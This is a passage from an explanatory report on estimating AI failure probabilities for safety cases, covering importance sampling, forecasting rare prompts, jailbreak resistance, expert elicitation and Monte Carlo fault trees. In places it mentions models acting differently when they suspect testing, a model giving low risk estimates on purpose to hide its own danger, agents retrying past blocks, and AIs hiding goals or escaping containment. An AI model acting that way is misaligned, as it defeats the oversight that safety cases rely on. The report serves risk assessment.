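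| Model | Queries with a harmful answer, one answer each | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The rise means that one harmless answer is very weak evidence about a query that thousands of people might ask. Olmo-3-7B isn't necessarily 60 times as dangerous as it looked, because the last column counts a query even if only one of its 10,000 answers is harmful.

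Taking 10,000 answers to every query is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with importance sampling, a standard method for estimating the probability of rare events. They sample from a less safe copy of the model, which produces harmful answers much more often, and then weight each answer to correct for the difference. For k sampled answers x₁ to xₖ, the estimated probability of harm is

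(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here p(xᵢ) is the probability that the original model gives answer xᵢ to the query, and q(xᵢ) is the probability that the copy gives it. The term h(xᵢ) is 1 if a judge, usually another AI model, classifies the answer as harmful, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 250 of 500 answers from the copy are harmful, and the copy was 5,000 times as likely as the original to give each harmful answer. The estimate is 250/500 × 1/5,000, or one in 10,000. With 500 answers from the original instead, the researchers would have had a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones. In practice the weights vary, and a few large ones can dominate the estimate, so the copy has to stay fairly close to the original.

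Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with those from sampling the original models 10,000 times per query. The two generally agreed. Importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough for probabilities of around one in 10,000. Below that, the comparison quickly becomes less useful, because 10,000 ordinary samples can't confirm very small estimates, such as one of five in a trillion for Phi-4. An estimate can also be too low if the copy rarely gives some type of harmful answer that the original can give, because a small sample will probably miss it.

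The method requires access to the model's internal weights, so a company that rents a model would have to ask the developer to apply it. The experiments covered single answers from models that do not reason at length before answering. Angell and colleagues give a formula for longer conversations but do not test it.

Nazeri and colleagues calculate a guaranteed minimum for the probability of harm instead of estimating that probability from samples. One weakness of the Clopper-Pearson interval is that its lower end stays at zero until a test produces a failure, and then jumps. In their example, samples at a less random setting of the model contained no harmful answers, while samples at a more random setting contained four. Their method treats all the possible answers to a prompt as a tree that branches at each word. A program searches for harmful branches and adds up their exact probabilities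 under the original model. The search will miss some harmful branches, so the total can't exceed the true probability of harm.

This lower bound is certain if the judge is right about the branches found. It can prove that a model is too dangerous but not that it is safe. If a company claimed a rate below one in a million for a certain prompt and the probabilities of the branches found added up to one in 100,000, the claim would be false. The company would learn very little from a total of one in a billion.

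### From test scale to deployment scale

Both methods work on one prompt at a time, but a deployed model receives many different prompts, and most of the danger may come from a few unusual ones that no test contained. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how bad those prompts will be.

Researchers first estimate each test prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour, and then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has moved a third of the way to zero, from −6 to −4. If it does the same with every further tenfold increase in prompts, it will be about −2.7 for the worst prompt in 10,000 and −1.8 for the worst in 100,000. That last prompt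 would produce the behaviour about one time in 60, compared with one time in 10,000 for the worst prompt tested.

The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that also deals with record floods. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). For a wide range of distributions, the extreme scores approach a straight line:

log(1/n) = aψ + b

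Here ψ is the score that one prompt in n exceeds. The method fits a line with parameters a and b to the ten highest test scores and extends it to the number of prompts expected in deployment.

They checked the forecasts against larger sets of up to 90,000 prompts. Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 prompts for misuse, made from a test of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the test sizes they tried, the forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. The forecasts were still off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so some must have been badly wrong. The line has only ten points, so one unusual prompt can tilt it.

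A company that expects a million prompts also needs the chance that at least one of them leads to harm. If prompt i has elicitation probability pᵢ and the model answers each prompt once, this chance is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The total probability of harm can be high even when each prompt is very unlikely to cause harm. For example, 100,000 prompts that each had a one-in-100,000 chance of producing harm would together have a 63% chance of producing it at least once.

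These forecasts seem accurate enough to warn a developer that a problem is likely to appear after release, but too rough to support a claim that the rate is below a particular limit. They also assume that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts.

### Does the test rate hold in use?

That assumption underlies every method so far, including the rule of three, and small changes can make it false. Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword 309 of their harmful queries in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one query about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.02% to 45% under the worst of the 25 wordings. A typical rewording would have less effect, but in a large deployment some users will happen upon the worst one.

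A good remedy is to draw the test from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. Researchers take past conversations between users and an older model, remove the final reply and have the new model write its own. They measure how often the new replies show a given kind of misbehaviour, and after release they compare this rate with the rate in real conversations.

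The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the study used about 1.3 million conversations, four models and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For one model, GPT-5.4, the researchers committed to their predictions before looking at any data from real use. Where the rate of a misbehaviour changed substantially from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for standard tests.

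This is the best evidence yet that a failure rate measured in tests can carry over to deployment, though a fault tree needs the size of a rate as well as its direction. The approach also cannot estimate the rates of very rare harms. Even if one model had produced all 1.3 million replies without a failure, the rule of three would support an upper limit on its failure rate of only about one in 430,000. The approach is harder to apply to an agent, because each action changes the situation for the next one. A company without its own records may still be able to use it, since Williams and colleagues found that simulations based on public collections of conversations were also informative.

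A more basic problem is that the rule of three assumes random trials, whereas an attacker searches for the input that works. A thousand random trials without a failure can miss an input that succeeds every time, and an attacker needs only one such input. AISI's testers found a way around the safeguards of every system they examined, according to the British government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, but the time they needed to find a general jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. For deliberate attacks, the effort skilled attackers need is therefore a more useful measurement than a failure rate. To turn it into a probability, the company would also have to estimate how many attackers would make that effort.

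Updating a model can make earlier test results out of date. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), quotes OpenAI's report that it adjusted when the two models refuse high-risk requests after "observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". A newer model can thus be worse than its predecessor at something the safety case depends on. A company can use the old results as a prior for the new version, but it should give them less weight than the number of trials suggests. Ten thousand trials of the old model without a failure might count as a hundred for the new one, and the company would have to justify that reduction.

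The judge that marks the results also makes mistakes. If it overlooks 30% of failures, 299 trials with no reported failure support a limit of 1.4% instead of 1%, and the company needs 427 such trials to support a limit of 1%. This correction works only if the company knows how often the judge overlooks failures. It can measure this by planting known failures, but the judge may do worse on kinds of failure that nobody thought to plant.

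False alarms matter more as the failure rate being measured gets smaller. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 and checked 10,000 answers to each query, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of queries, even if the model were perfectly safe. The low figures for Phi-4 and Olmo-3-7B suggest that the judge used by Angell and colleagues raised fewer false alarms than this, at least on those models' answers. Even so, people should read the flagged answers before a company relies on a rate this small. Jones and colleagues avoided using a judge in most of their misuse experiments by measuring the probability of one specific harmful answer or keyword, but a model can give the same dangerous information in many other words.

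A model may also behave differently if it suspects it is being tested, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) warns that this can make the measured rate too high or too low.

Most of these objections apply to the company's sandbox test of L. The test used tasks designed to tempt the agent, in a copy of the company's systems that may lack some of the real tools. If L were 5% in use instead of 1%, the chance of permanent loss per attempt would rise from 0.00149 to 0.00345, and a longer sandbox test would not reveal that L was higher.

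Records from real use would help. A vendor with 1,000 similar customers could expect to collect records of 299 harmful attempts in about two months, if the customers noticed and reported them. A single company about to deploy its first agent has no such records, so it needs people who know both the sandbox and real use to judge how much to allow for the difference between them.

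## How far can expert judgement fill the gaps?

Experts can give a usable range for a probability that nobody can measure, but it is hard to tell whether the range is right. Most checks on expert estimates of AI risk have tested whether the estimates are consistent or the experts agree, and few have compared the estimates with a known answer.

The company still needs to estimate L, the chance that a harmful action in real use runs through an unconnected tool. It could ask the engineer who set up the tools, but one person may forget a tool or be overconfident. It could instead use structured expert elicitation, which means asking several people in a fixed way, recording their reasons and combining their answers.

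### Running a panel

Many elicitation procedures descend from the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts give estimates with written reasons, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their estimates. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) report in *Scalable Delphi* that a three-round study typically takes three to four months. They also cite a 1990 risk assessment of five American nuclear plants that took several hundred experts and several years.

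The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a modified Delphi with two rounds. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe how the AI risk organisation SaferAI uses it. The company could use it to estimate L as follows:

1. **Training.** Five people study the fault tree, the sandbox results and the agent's list of tools, and practise on questions with known answers. They all get the same precise question: out of 1,000 harmful actions that this agent attempts in use, how many would run through an unconnected tool?
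2. **Individual estimates.** Working alone, each person gives the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and their confidence (from 50% to 100%) that the truth lies within the range. They also write down their reasons.
3. **Discussion.** A facilitator shows the group all the estimates and concentrates on the largest disagreements. One person may turn out to have counted a tool that the others forgot.
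4. **Revision.** Everyone gives a second estimate in private. They don't have to agree, or to change their minds.
5. **Aggregation.** The analyst combines the second estimates.

People tend to give ranges that are too narrow, and the order of the questions in step 2 is meant to reduce this. Since the panel members choose their own confidence levels, the analyst has to convert their ranges to a common level. Suppose one member's best guess is 1%, and they are 60% confident that the true value is between 0.4% and 3%. A simple way to get a 90% range is to multiply the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/60, which gives 0.1% to 4%.

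How the analyst combines the estimates also matters. Suppose the five best guesses are 0.3%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5%. Their median is 1%, which leaves the chance of permanent loss at 0.00149 per attempt, but their mean is 1.76%, which raises it to 0.00186. If the company trusts all five people equally and treats each best guess as that person's average, it should use the mean to calculate expected losses, because the result rises linearly with L. The median would still be 1% if the most worried person had said 50%, even though that person may be the one who remembered the extra tool.

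### Weighting experts by their accuracy

The IDEA protocol usually gives every expert the same weight. In 1991, the mathematician Roger Cooke proposed a different method, in which experts also answer calibration questions whose answers the analyst knows but they don't. The experts who do best on these questions get the most weight on the real ones.

For each question, an expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. If the expert is well calibrated, then out of 20 true answers about one should fall below the 5th percentile, nine between the 5th and the 50th, nine between the 50th and the 95th, and one above the 95th. The analyst measures the mismatch as

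2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the expected share of answers in each of the four intervals, and sᵢ is the observed share. The calibration score is the approximate chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large. An expert with 2, 8, 8 and 2 answers in the four intervals scores 0.62. An overconfident expert with 6, 4, 4 and 6 scores about 0.000001. Each expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by a second score that is higher for narrower ranges, so the overconfident expert has almost no influence, however narrow their ranges are.

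*Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) tested the method on 33 studies, using some of the calibration questions to set the weights and the rest to score the result. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 26 studies on a measure that combines accuracy with narrowness, but the advantage came from narrower ranges, and equal weights were better calibrated. In a safety case, a range that is too narrow is usually more dangerous than one that is too wide, so this result is not a strong reason to abandon equal weights.

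The IDEA protocol has also done well where researchers could check the answers. In *Eliciting Improved Quantitative Judgements Using the IDEA Protocol* (2018), Hemming and colleagues asked 76 people to predict 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. The groups' pooled estimates almost always beat those of individuals, and discussion improved them further. An analyst can combine the two methods by adding calibration questions to an IDEA panel. For AI, calibration questions that resemble the real ones are hard to find, but the resemblance matters because someone who is good at predicting coral cover may be bad at predicting how often a monitor fails.

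### SaferAI's cyber risk models

SaferAI has made the most detailed attempt to apply structured elicitation to AI. Its method has six steps, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply them to cyberattacks:

1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. SaferAI kept nine, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state.
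2. Break each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. SaferAI splits the chance of success into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics.
3. Estimate each factor for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI, using incident data and case studies. A specialist reviews each of these baseline models.
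4. Choose measurements of AI capability. SaferAI examined more than 20 benchmarks and kept two: Cybench, with 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, with 40 real software vulnerabilities.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change with the AI's capability.
6. Combine the factors by drawing values at random from the experts' ranges many times.

In the fifth step, the analysts rank a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and choose about five. For each task, experts suppose that it is the hardest one an AI model can solve more than nine times out of ten. They estimate, for example, the chance that a criminal group with full access to this model would get into a victim's network. Their estimates give points on a curve. When a new model comes out, anyone can use its benchmark result to read an estimate off the curve without consulting the experts again. The company could draw a similar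 curve for H, the reviewer's miss rate, by asking how many harmful actions the reviewer would miss from agents of increasing ability.

Giving these estimates takes a lot of the experts' time. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. They estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. That scenario had ten factors, so each person had to give 50 estimates per round. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five different experts, and had a human specialist check its answers for implausible values.

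In seven of the nine scenarios, the models estimated that expected yearly damage would be above the baseline if attackers used the best AI of late 2025, and higher still if they had an AI that could solve every task on both benchmarks. At the 2025 level, expected damage increased most for phishing by amateurs. No single factor explained the increases across all scenarios. Because the method multiplies the factors, small increases in several of them can produce a large increase in expected damage. If AI raised each of the four factors by 50%, expected damage would be about five times as high.

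Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Claude reasoned that AI tools would sometimes mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But it also gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline, which removed some of the extreme values and lowered the average. So at least part of the fall comes from how Claude expressed its uncertainty.

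The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. One reason may be that a probability cannot exceed 100%. This suggests the company should be especially careful with its assumption of two harmful attempts a year, the only input to its yearly figure that is not a probability. If a panel's estimates ranged from 0.2 to 20 attempts a year, the expected number of losses would range from about 0.0003 to 0.03 a year.

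SaferAI advises against using its exact numbers for decisions. It also assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, so its estimates describe misuse after the AI's safeguards have failed. A safety case also needs an estimate of how likely those safeguards are to fail.

### Narrow questions and broad ones

Murray and colleagues prefer asking experts narrow questions to asking them for the total risk, because narrow questions are easier to answer and the answers show which steps contribute most to the risk. They concede that this approach can also lose information. An expert who estimates an attacker's overall chance of getting into a network may allow for routes that nobody has listed, while a detailed model includes only the listed ones.

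Experts can also accept every number in a model but reject its total because they doubt how the model combines the numbers. Their agreement on the inputs is then weak evidence for the result. For instance, SaferAI's models treat the number of attackers and the chance of success as independent, but successful attacks may attract more attackers.

The company could ask its panel both kinds of question. Its tree implies one permanent loss about every 340 years. If the panel directly estimated one every 50 years, either the panel would be too pessimistic or the tree would be missing something, and the panel's written reasons might show which. The panel should give its direct estimate before seeing the tree's result, to avoid being influenced by it.

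### A test with false estimates

To test one of its reviewers, SaferAI falsified three of the 12 probabilities in the baseline model it gave him, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three.

| Step of the attack | Original best guess | False best guess | Reviewer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high; perhaps 60% |
| Gaining administrator access | 70% | 90% | A little high |
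| Collecting data to steal | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be a significant obstacle for the attacker |

Murray and colleagues conclude that the review process works as planned, at least for cybersecurity, but their evidence doesn't fully support this. They had warned the reviewer that the model might contain false values, and two of his three objections were mild. They also don't report what he thought of the nine genuine estimates, so the test doesn't show whether he could tell them apart from the three false ones.

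The test suggests that a specialist can notice a large distortion even when it comes with a plausible explanation. It cannot show that the original estimates were accurate, because they were compared only with the reviewer's opinion. The company could run a better version by not warning the reviewer, counting objections to genuine estimates, and including some probabilities it has measured.

### Language models as experts

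SaferAI turned to language models because its nine scenarios needed thousands of estimates. Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Simulated Expert Judgement for Quantitative AI Risk Estimation*, first put the simulated experts through four tests, which Murray and colleagues summarise:

- Could they predict from a description how long a Cybench task had taken the fastest human team?
- Did their estimates of risk rise as the AI in question could solve harder tasks?
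- Did the estimates move in the right direction when the attacker became more skilled or the defences changed?
- Did the estimates match those of two groups of human experts?

The simulated experts detected signs of difficulty in the first test and behaved sensibly in the second and third. In the fourth, they closely matched only one of the two human groups.

Only the first test compared the simulated experts' answers with known facts, and those facts concerned the difficulty of puzzles, not the success of attacks. The second and third tested internal consistency, so an estimator whose probabilities were always half the true value would pass both. It would also do well in a further check, in which SaferAI based the estimates on two different benchmarks and got results within 3.6 percentage points of each other. In the later ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues found that the simulated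 experts were sometimes inconsistent, predicting less risk from an AI that could solve harder tasks.

A model's agreement with one human panel is weak evidence that its estimates are accurate if human panels disagree with each other. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, describe a pilot study in which two panels estimated the chance that attackers would succeed in developing malware with an AI's help. The panels' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, according to Lorenz and Fritz, who later put the same questions to simulated panels. GPT-5.1's estimates were on average within 5 points of those from the human panel that gave the higher estimates. GPT-5.1 could plausibly stand in for that panel, but nobody knows which panel was right.

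In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but some of their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. Because the method multiplies these factors, a company that used only the simulated panel could have estimated an increase in total risk less than a tenth as large as the human experts did.

Lorenz and Fritz tested accuracy more directly. They hid one AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked language models, acting as simulated experts, to estimate it from the other agents' scores. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the other agents' average. This is good evidence that language models can fill a gap in a table of similar results. They did worst on the strongest agents in one benchmark, where they had to extrapolate beyond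 the scores they were given. Their accuracy also depended on knowing which agents were involved. When the researchers hid the names, the positive correlation with the true scores disappeared on two of the three benchmarks. A company with a new agent and an untested monitor is closer to the test with hidden names.

The simulated experts were also overconfident. Their plausible ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Giving one model several personalities does little to help, because their answers are so similar. On a set of ransomware questions, different personalities of the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round and by 0.5 after feedback, while the same personality on different models still differed by 4.4. Five personalities of one model are therefore closer to one expert than to a panel of five, and the first-round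 spread between different models is a better sign of uncertainty.

Simulated panels make mistakes easier to trace and correct. In one question, attackers received a ransom in 30% of attacks, and those payments averaged $550,000. Lorenz and Fritz wanted an estimate of the payment in attacks where a ransom was paid, but most of the simulated experts started from $165,000, the average over all attacks. The researchers found the misunderstanding in the written reasoning, reworded the question and ran it again. Reconvening human experts for this would have been slow and expensive.

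Using AI to estimate the risk of AI is also circular. If the company's monitor and its simulated experts run on the same model, the experts may miss the same attacks as the monitor. A model trying to hide its own dangerous behaviour could also give low estimates on purpose. Using a model from another developer reduces both problems, but developers train their models on much of the same text, so the models probably share some blind spots. Because simulated experts are easy to question repeatedly, a company may also be tempted to reword the questions until it likes the answer. It should fix the questions and the model in advance, and report every run.

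For now, simulated experts seem most useful for drafting estimates and raising considerations that a human panel has missed. Their agreement with the panel should not count as independent confirmation.

### Experts' record on AI

Forecasts of AI progress are among the few expert judgements about AI that anyone has scored on a large scale. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) reviewed 18 months of these forecasts and found that almost everyone had expected too little progress. The public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record on other kinds of question, were furthest off. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who had been more bullish than most, had predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, but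 AI models reached 94% by September.

This record is a good reason to distrust any estimate that depends on how capable AI will be in a year. For example, a panel that expects next year's agent to be only slightly better at finding unconnected tools will probably set L too low. SaferAI's approach partly avoids the problem, because its experts estimate the risk at a given level of capability and don't have to predict when AI will reach it. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* uses similar conditional questions. Its 46 experts gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths, rising to 1.5% if language models had certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

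Todd scored predictions about future AI systems, so the results don't show that experts underestimate how often an existing safeguard, such as a monitor, fails. Even for future systems, experts could overestimate or underestimate the monitor's miss rate, because the monitor is also an AI and may improve faster than they expect. The company also shouldn't give the most weight to whoever predicted AI progress best. That would favour the leaders of AI companies, who have a financial interest in the safety of their products and may be worse at judging it than at predicting benchmark scores.

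There seems to be no comparable record for estimates of safeguard failure, but the company can start one. Before each test of the monitor, the reviewer or the backups, panel members can write down a 90% range for the result. If 12 of the first 20 results fell outside someone's ranges, the company should not rely on that person's range for L. These questions are much closer to the real one than questions about AI progress are, but they still concern tests. To learn how well the panel judges the difference between tests and real use, the company has to record the panel's predictions before deployment and compare them with what happens afterwards. Until it has done that, it should put the panel's whole range for L into the fault tree, not just the best guess.

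## How does uncertainty in the inputs reach the final figure?

In Monte Carlo propagation, an analyst draws a random value for each uncertain input to a fault tree, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the final figure is. In the company's example, the single estimate of 0.0015 per attempt becomes a range from about 0.0006 to 0.007, with a mean of 0.0027. The range covers only the uncertainty that the analyst puts in, so it can still be much too narrow.

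### Choosing the distributions

The analyst first gives each uncertain input a probability distribution. Three kinds are common:

- **Beta** distributions suit test results. If the monitor missed 10 of 100 planted actions, and the company began by treating every miss rate as equally likely, the result is Beta(11, 91). It puts 90% of the probability between about 6% and 16%.
- **Lognormal** distributions suit inputs that could be wrong by some factor. The analyst needs only a median and an error factor, which is the 95th percentile divided by the median. With a median of 1% and an error factor of 10, there is a 5% chance that the true value is above 10% and a 5% chance that it is below 0.1%.
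- **Triangular** distributions suit an expert's lowest, most likely and highest values. They are easy to explain, but they rule out anything beyond the two ends.

SaferAI fits distributions to its experts' ranges, as Murray and colleagues describe.

The choice of distribution matters most when the range is wide. Suppose the company's panel says that L, the chance that a harmful action uses an unconnected tool, is probably about 1% but could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. A triangular distribution with these three values has a mean of 3.7%. A lognormal with a median of 1% and an error factor of 10 has a mean of 2.7%. The company can't tell from the panel's numbers which is right, so it should try both.

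Suppose the company settles on lognormal distributions for all four inputs, with the earlier point values as medians:

| Input | Median | Error factor | 5th to 95th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M: the monitor misses the action | 10% | 1.5 | 6.7% to 15% | 10.3% |
| H: the reviewer misses it | 20% | 2 | 10% to 40% | 21.9% |
| R: recovery fails | 5% | 2 | 2.5% to 10% | 5.5% |
| L: the action uses an unconnected tool | 1% | 10 | 0.1% to 10% | 2.7% |

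M has the smallest error factor because the monitor is the easiest safeguard to test. L has the largest because nobody has measured it in real use. The means come from the formula

mean = median × exp(σ²/2), where σ = ln(error factor)/1.645

For L, σ is 1.40, so the mean is 0.01 × exp(0.98), or 0.0266.

### Running the simulation

The company then repeats three steps, perhaps 10,000 times:

1. Draw one value for each input from its distribution.
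2. Calculate the fault tree with those values.
3. Store the result.

One draw might give M = 0.09, H = 0.25, R = 0.04 and L = 0.03. Both checks then miss the action with probability 0.0225, the action runs with probability 0.0518, and the data is permanently lost with probability 0.0021. The next draw might give a probability of permanent loss of 0.0008. L has a lognormal distribution, which has no upper limit, so about one draw in 2,000 gives it a value above 100%. The company should reset these values to 100%, which lowers the mean result by less than 1%.

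When it has finished, the company averages the results to get the mean and sorts them to get the percentiles:

| Chance of permanent loss per attempt | |
|---|---|
| Original point value | 0.0015 |
| 5th percentile | 0.0006 |
| Median | 0.0017 |
| Mean | 0.0027 |
| 95th percentile | 0.007 |

With two attempts a year, the mean corresponds to one permanent loss about every 190 years, compared with every 340 years for the point value.

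The mean is higher than the point value because the distributions are lopsided. L can be 9 percentage points above its median but less than 1 point below it, so the high draws raise the average more than the low draws reduce it. Replacing the median of L alone with its mean raises the result from 0.0015 to 0.0023. Using the means of the other three inputs as well raises it to 0.0027.

The company could therefore have found the mean without a simulation, by putting the mean of each input into the original formula. This works because the inputs are independent and each appears only once in the tree. It doesn't work if the company estimates several inputs from the same data, because it then has to sample them jointly. This method also gives no percentiles. In its guidance, the NRC tells analysts to use means as their point values, since most of its risk limits apply to the mean. In typical nuclear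 assessments the mean falls between the 70th and 80th percentiles of the final distribution, and in the company's example it is at about the 71st.

The point value is at only about the 41st percentile, so there is nearly a 60% chance that the true figure is higher. A reader who sees only the point value can't know this. Lee and colleagues give an example of a safety argument in which an AI system is acceptable because its risk score of 0.18 is below the organisation's limit of 0.25. If the 0.18 were the median of a lognormal distribution with an error factor of 2, there would be a 22% chance that the true score was over the limit.

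### What more draws can and can't do

A simulation with a finite number of draws has some sampling error. The NRC measures it with the standard error of the mean, σ/√n, where σ is now the standard deviation of the results and n is the number of draws. In the company's example, σ is about 0.0036. With 10,000 draws the standard error is 0.000036, or about 1.4% of the mean, and with 40,000 it is half that.

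Analysts can reduce sampling error with less computation by using Latin hypercube sampling. They divide each input's distribution into equally likely slices and draw once from each, so that no part of the range goes unsampled by chance.

Neither method reduces the company's uncertainty about L. After a million draws, the company would know the mean of its assumed distribution almost exactly, but the 5th and 95th percentiles would still be about 0.0006 and 0.007. The company needs better evidence about the inputs to narrow that range, so readers can infer very little about the quality of the estimate from the number of simulations.

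### Separating chance from ignorance

The simulation so far covers only epistemic uncertainty about the probabilities. To add the aleatory uncertainty in what happens each year while keeping the two kinds separate, analysts use nested loops. The outer loop draws a set of probabilities, and the inner loop simulates many years of operation using that set. The process then repeats with a new set.

The separation matters to a vendor that sells the same agent to 1,000 companies, which together should expect 2,000 harmful attempts a year. If their safeguards all have the same failure rates, the vendor should expect about five permanent losses a year at the mean, about one at the 5th percentile and about 14 at the 95th. The chance of a year without a loss is 30% at the 5th percentile and almost zero at the 95th. A single loop that drew new probabilities for each customer would hide this range. Its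 total would nearly always be close to five, because high draws for some customers would offset low draws for others.

A formula can replace the inner loop for a small tree, but larger models need a lot of computing. *Representation of Analysis Results Involving Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Helton, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) estimates the yearly chance that waves would break a coastal dike. The outer loop drew eight poorly known quantities, such as the thickness of the dike's blocks, and the inner loop drew the height and steepness of the waves. The outer loop used 10,256 sets of values, each with 10 million simulated years, for a total of over 100 billion calculations.

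Each pass through the outer loop gives one risk curve, so the two loops produce the family of curves that Kaplan and Garrick wanted. Touzet and colleagues place such a family at Level 5, the highest level on a scale by the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell. Level 1 on that scale only identifies the worst case.

It isn't always clear which loop an input belongs in. The University of Waterloo's *Separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments* says this causes much confusion. For example, the reviewer's miss rate may be 15% in the morning and 30% late in the day. That variation belongs in the inner loop, while the company's uncertainty about the two figures belongs in the outer one.

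### A narrow interval for loss of control

Researchers have started to use Monte Carlo propagation for AI risk. In SaferAI's models of cyberattacks, the distribution of expected yearly damage widened in almost every scenario as the AI became more capable. This seems reasonable, since experts know less about the effects of more capable systems.

A bowtie study from June 2026 produced a much narrower result on a much harder question, whether people will lose control of advanced AI by 2070. The researchers listed six threats, including an AI that repeatedly improves itself, an AI that hides its real goals, and deliberate misuse. They gave each threat two or three barriers, such as containment or limits on computing power. They multiplied each threat's base rate by the failure probabilities of its barriers, then added the six products. For the self-improving AI, the product is 0.15 × 0.6 × 0.4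 × 0.45, or 1.6%.

Every input had a triangular distribution. Across 1,000 draws, the median probability of losing control was 12.8%, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%. By comparison, one survey that the paper cites gave a range from 10% to 80% for similar scenarios.

The interval is narrow mainly because the researchers drew every input independently. In a typical draw, some threats have high base rates and others have low ones, so the errors largely cancel. All six base rates would fall in the lowest tenth of their distributions in only one draw in a million. When the researchers set all six to the bottom of their ranges and left the barriers unchanged, the probability of losing control fell to 8.2%. With all six at the top, it rose to 17.9%. Both figures are well outside the 90% interval.

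Moving the base rates together is more realistic than drawing them independently. Several of them come from the same survey of AI researchers and the same few writers, and the rates for self-improvement and power-seeking both depend on how soon highly capable AI arrives, so an error in that forecast would shift both rates in the same direction. If all six products rose and fell together, the interval would be about 2.4 times as wide. Some barriers also appear against several threats, with a separate draw each time. For instance, "scalable alignment techniques" appear against three threats, although a flaw in them would probably weaken all three defences.

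Even a wider interval would depend on ranges that have little evidence behind them. Most of the ranges for the barriers' failure probabilities extend only 10 percentage points on either side of the best guess. The researchers inferred many of these probabilities from sources that give no figure. Their range of 50% to 70% for containment failing comes partly from accounts of a role-playing game in which one person, playing an AI, tries to persuade another to let it out.

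The study's formula multiplies severity by the 12.8% chance of losing control, so its result of 1.85 out of 10 is not evidence that a loss of control would be mild. The researchers report 1.85 as the expected severity if people lose control, and take it as a sign that safeguards would limit the damage. Without the multiplication, their inputs give about 14 on a scale that ends at 10, because the formula adds up six consequences that can happen together.

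The researchers describe the narrow interval as a sign of robustness under their assumptions, but they also warn that barriers might fail together. Someone who accepts the study's base rates and barriers should put the risk at around one in eight, though the study gives no good reason to exclude 5% or 30%. The researchers published every input, so anyone can check the calculation.

### Model choice and missing causes

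Sampling the inputs jointly would fix only part of the problem, because a simulation varies the numbers in a model but not its structure. The NRC uses the term "model uncertainty" for cases where there are several reasonable ways to model something and none is clearly more correct.

The company's tree assumes that the agent gives up when a safeguard blocks it. If the agent instead made up to ten independent tries, the chance that one of them ran would be about 26%, and the chance of permanent loss would be 0.013. That is nearly nine times the original point value and almost twice the 95th percentile from the simulation. Running more draws of the original model would not have shown how much this assumption mattered.

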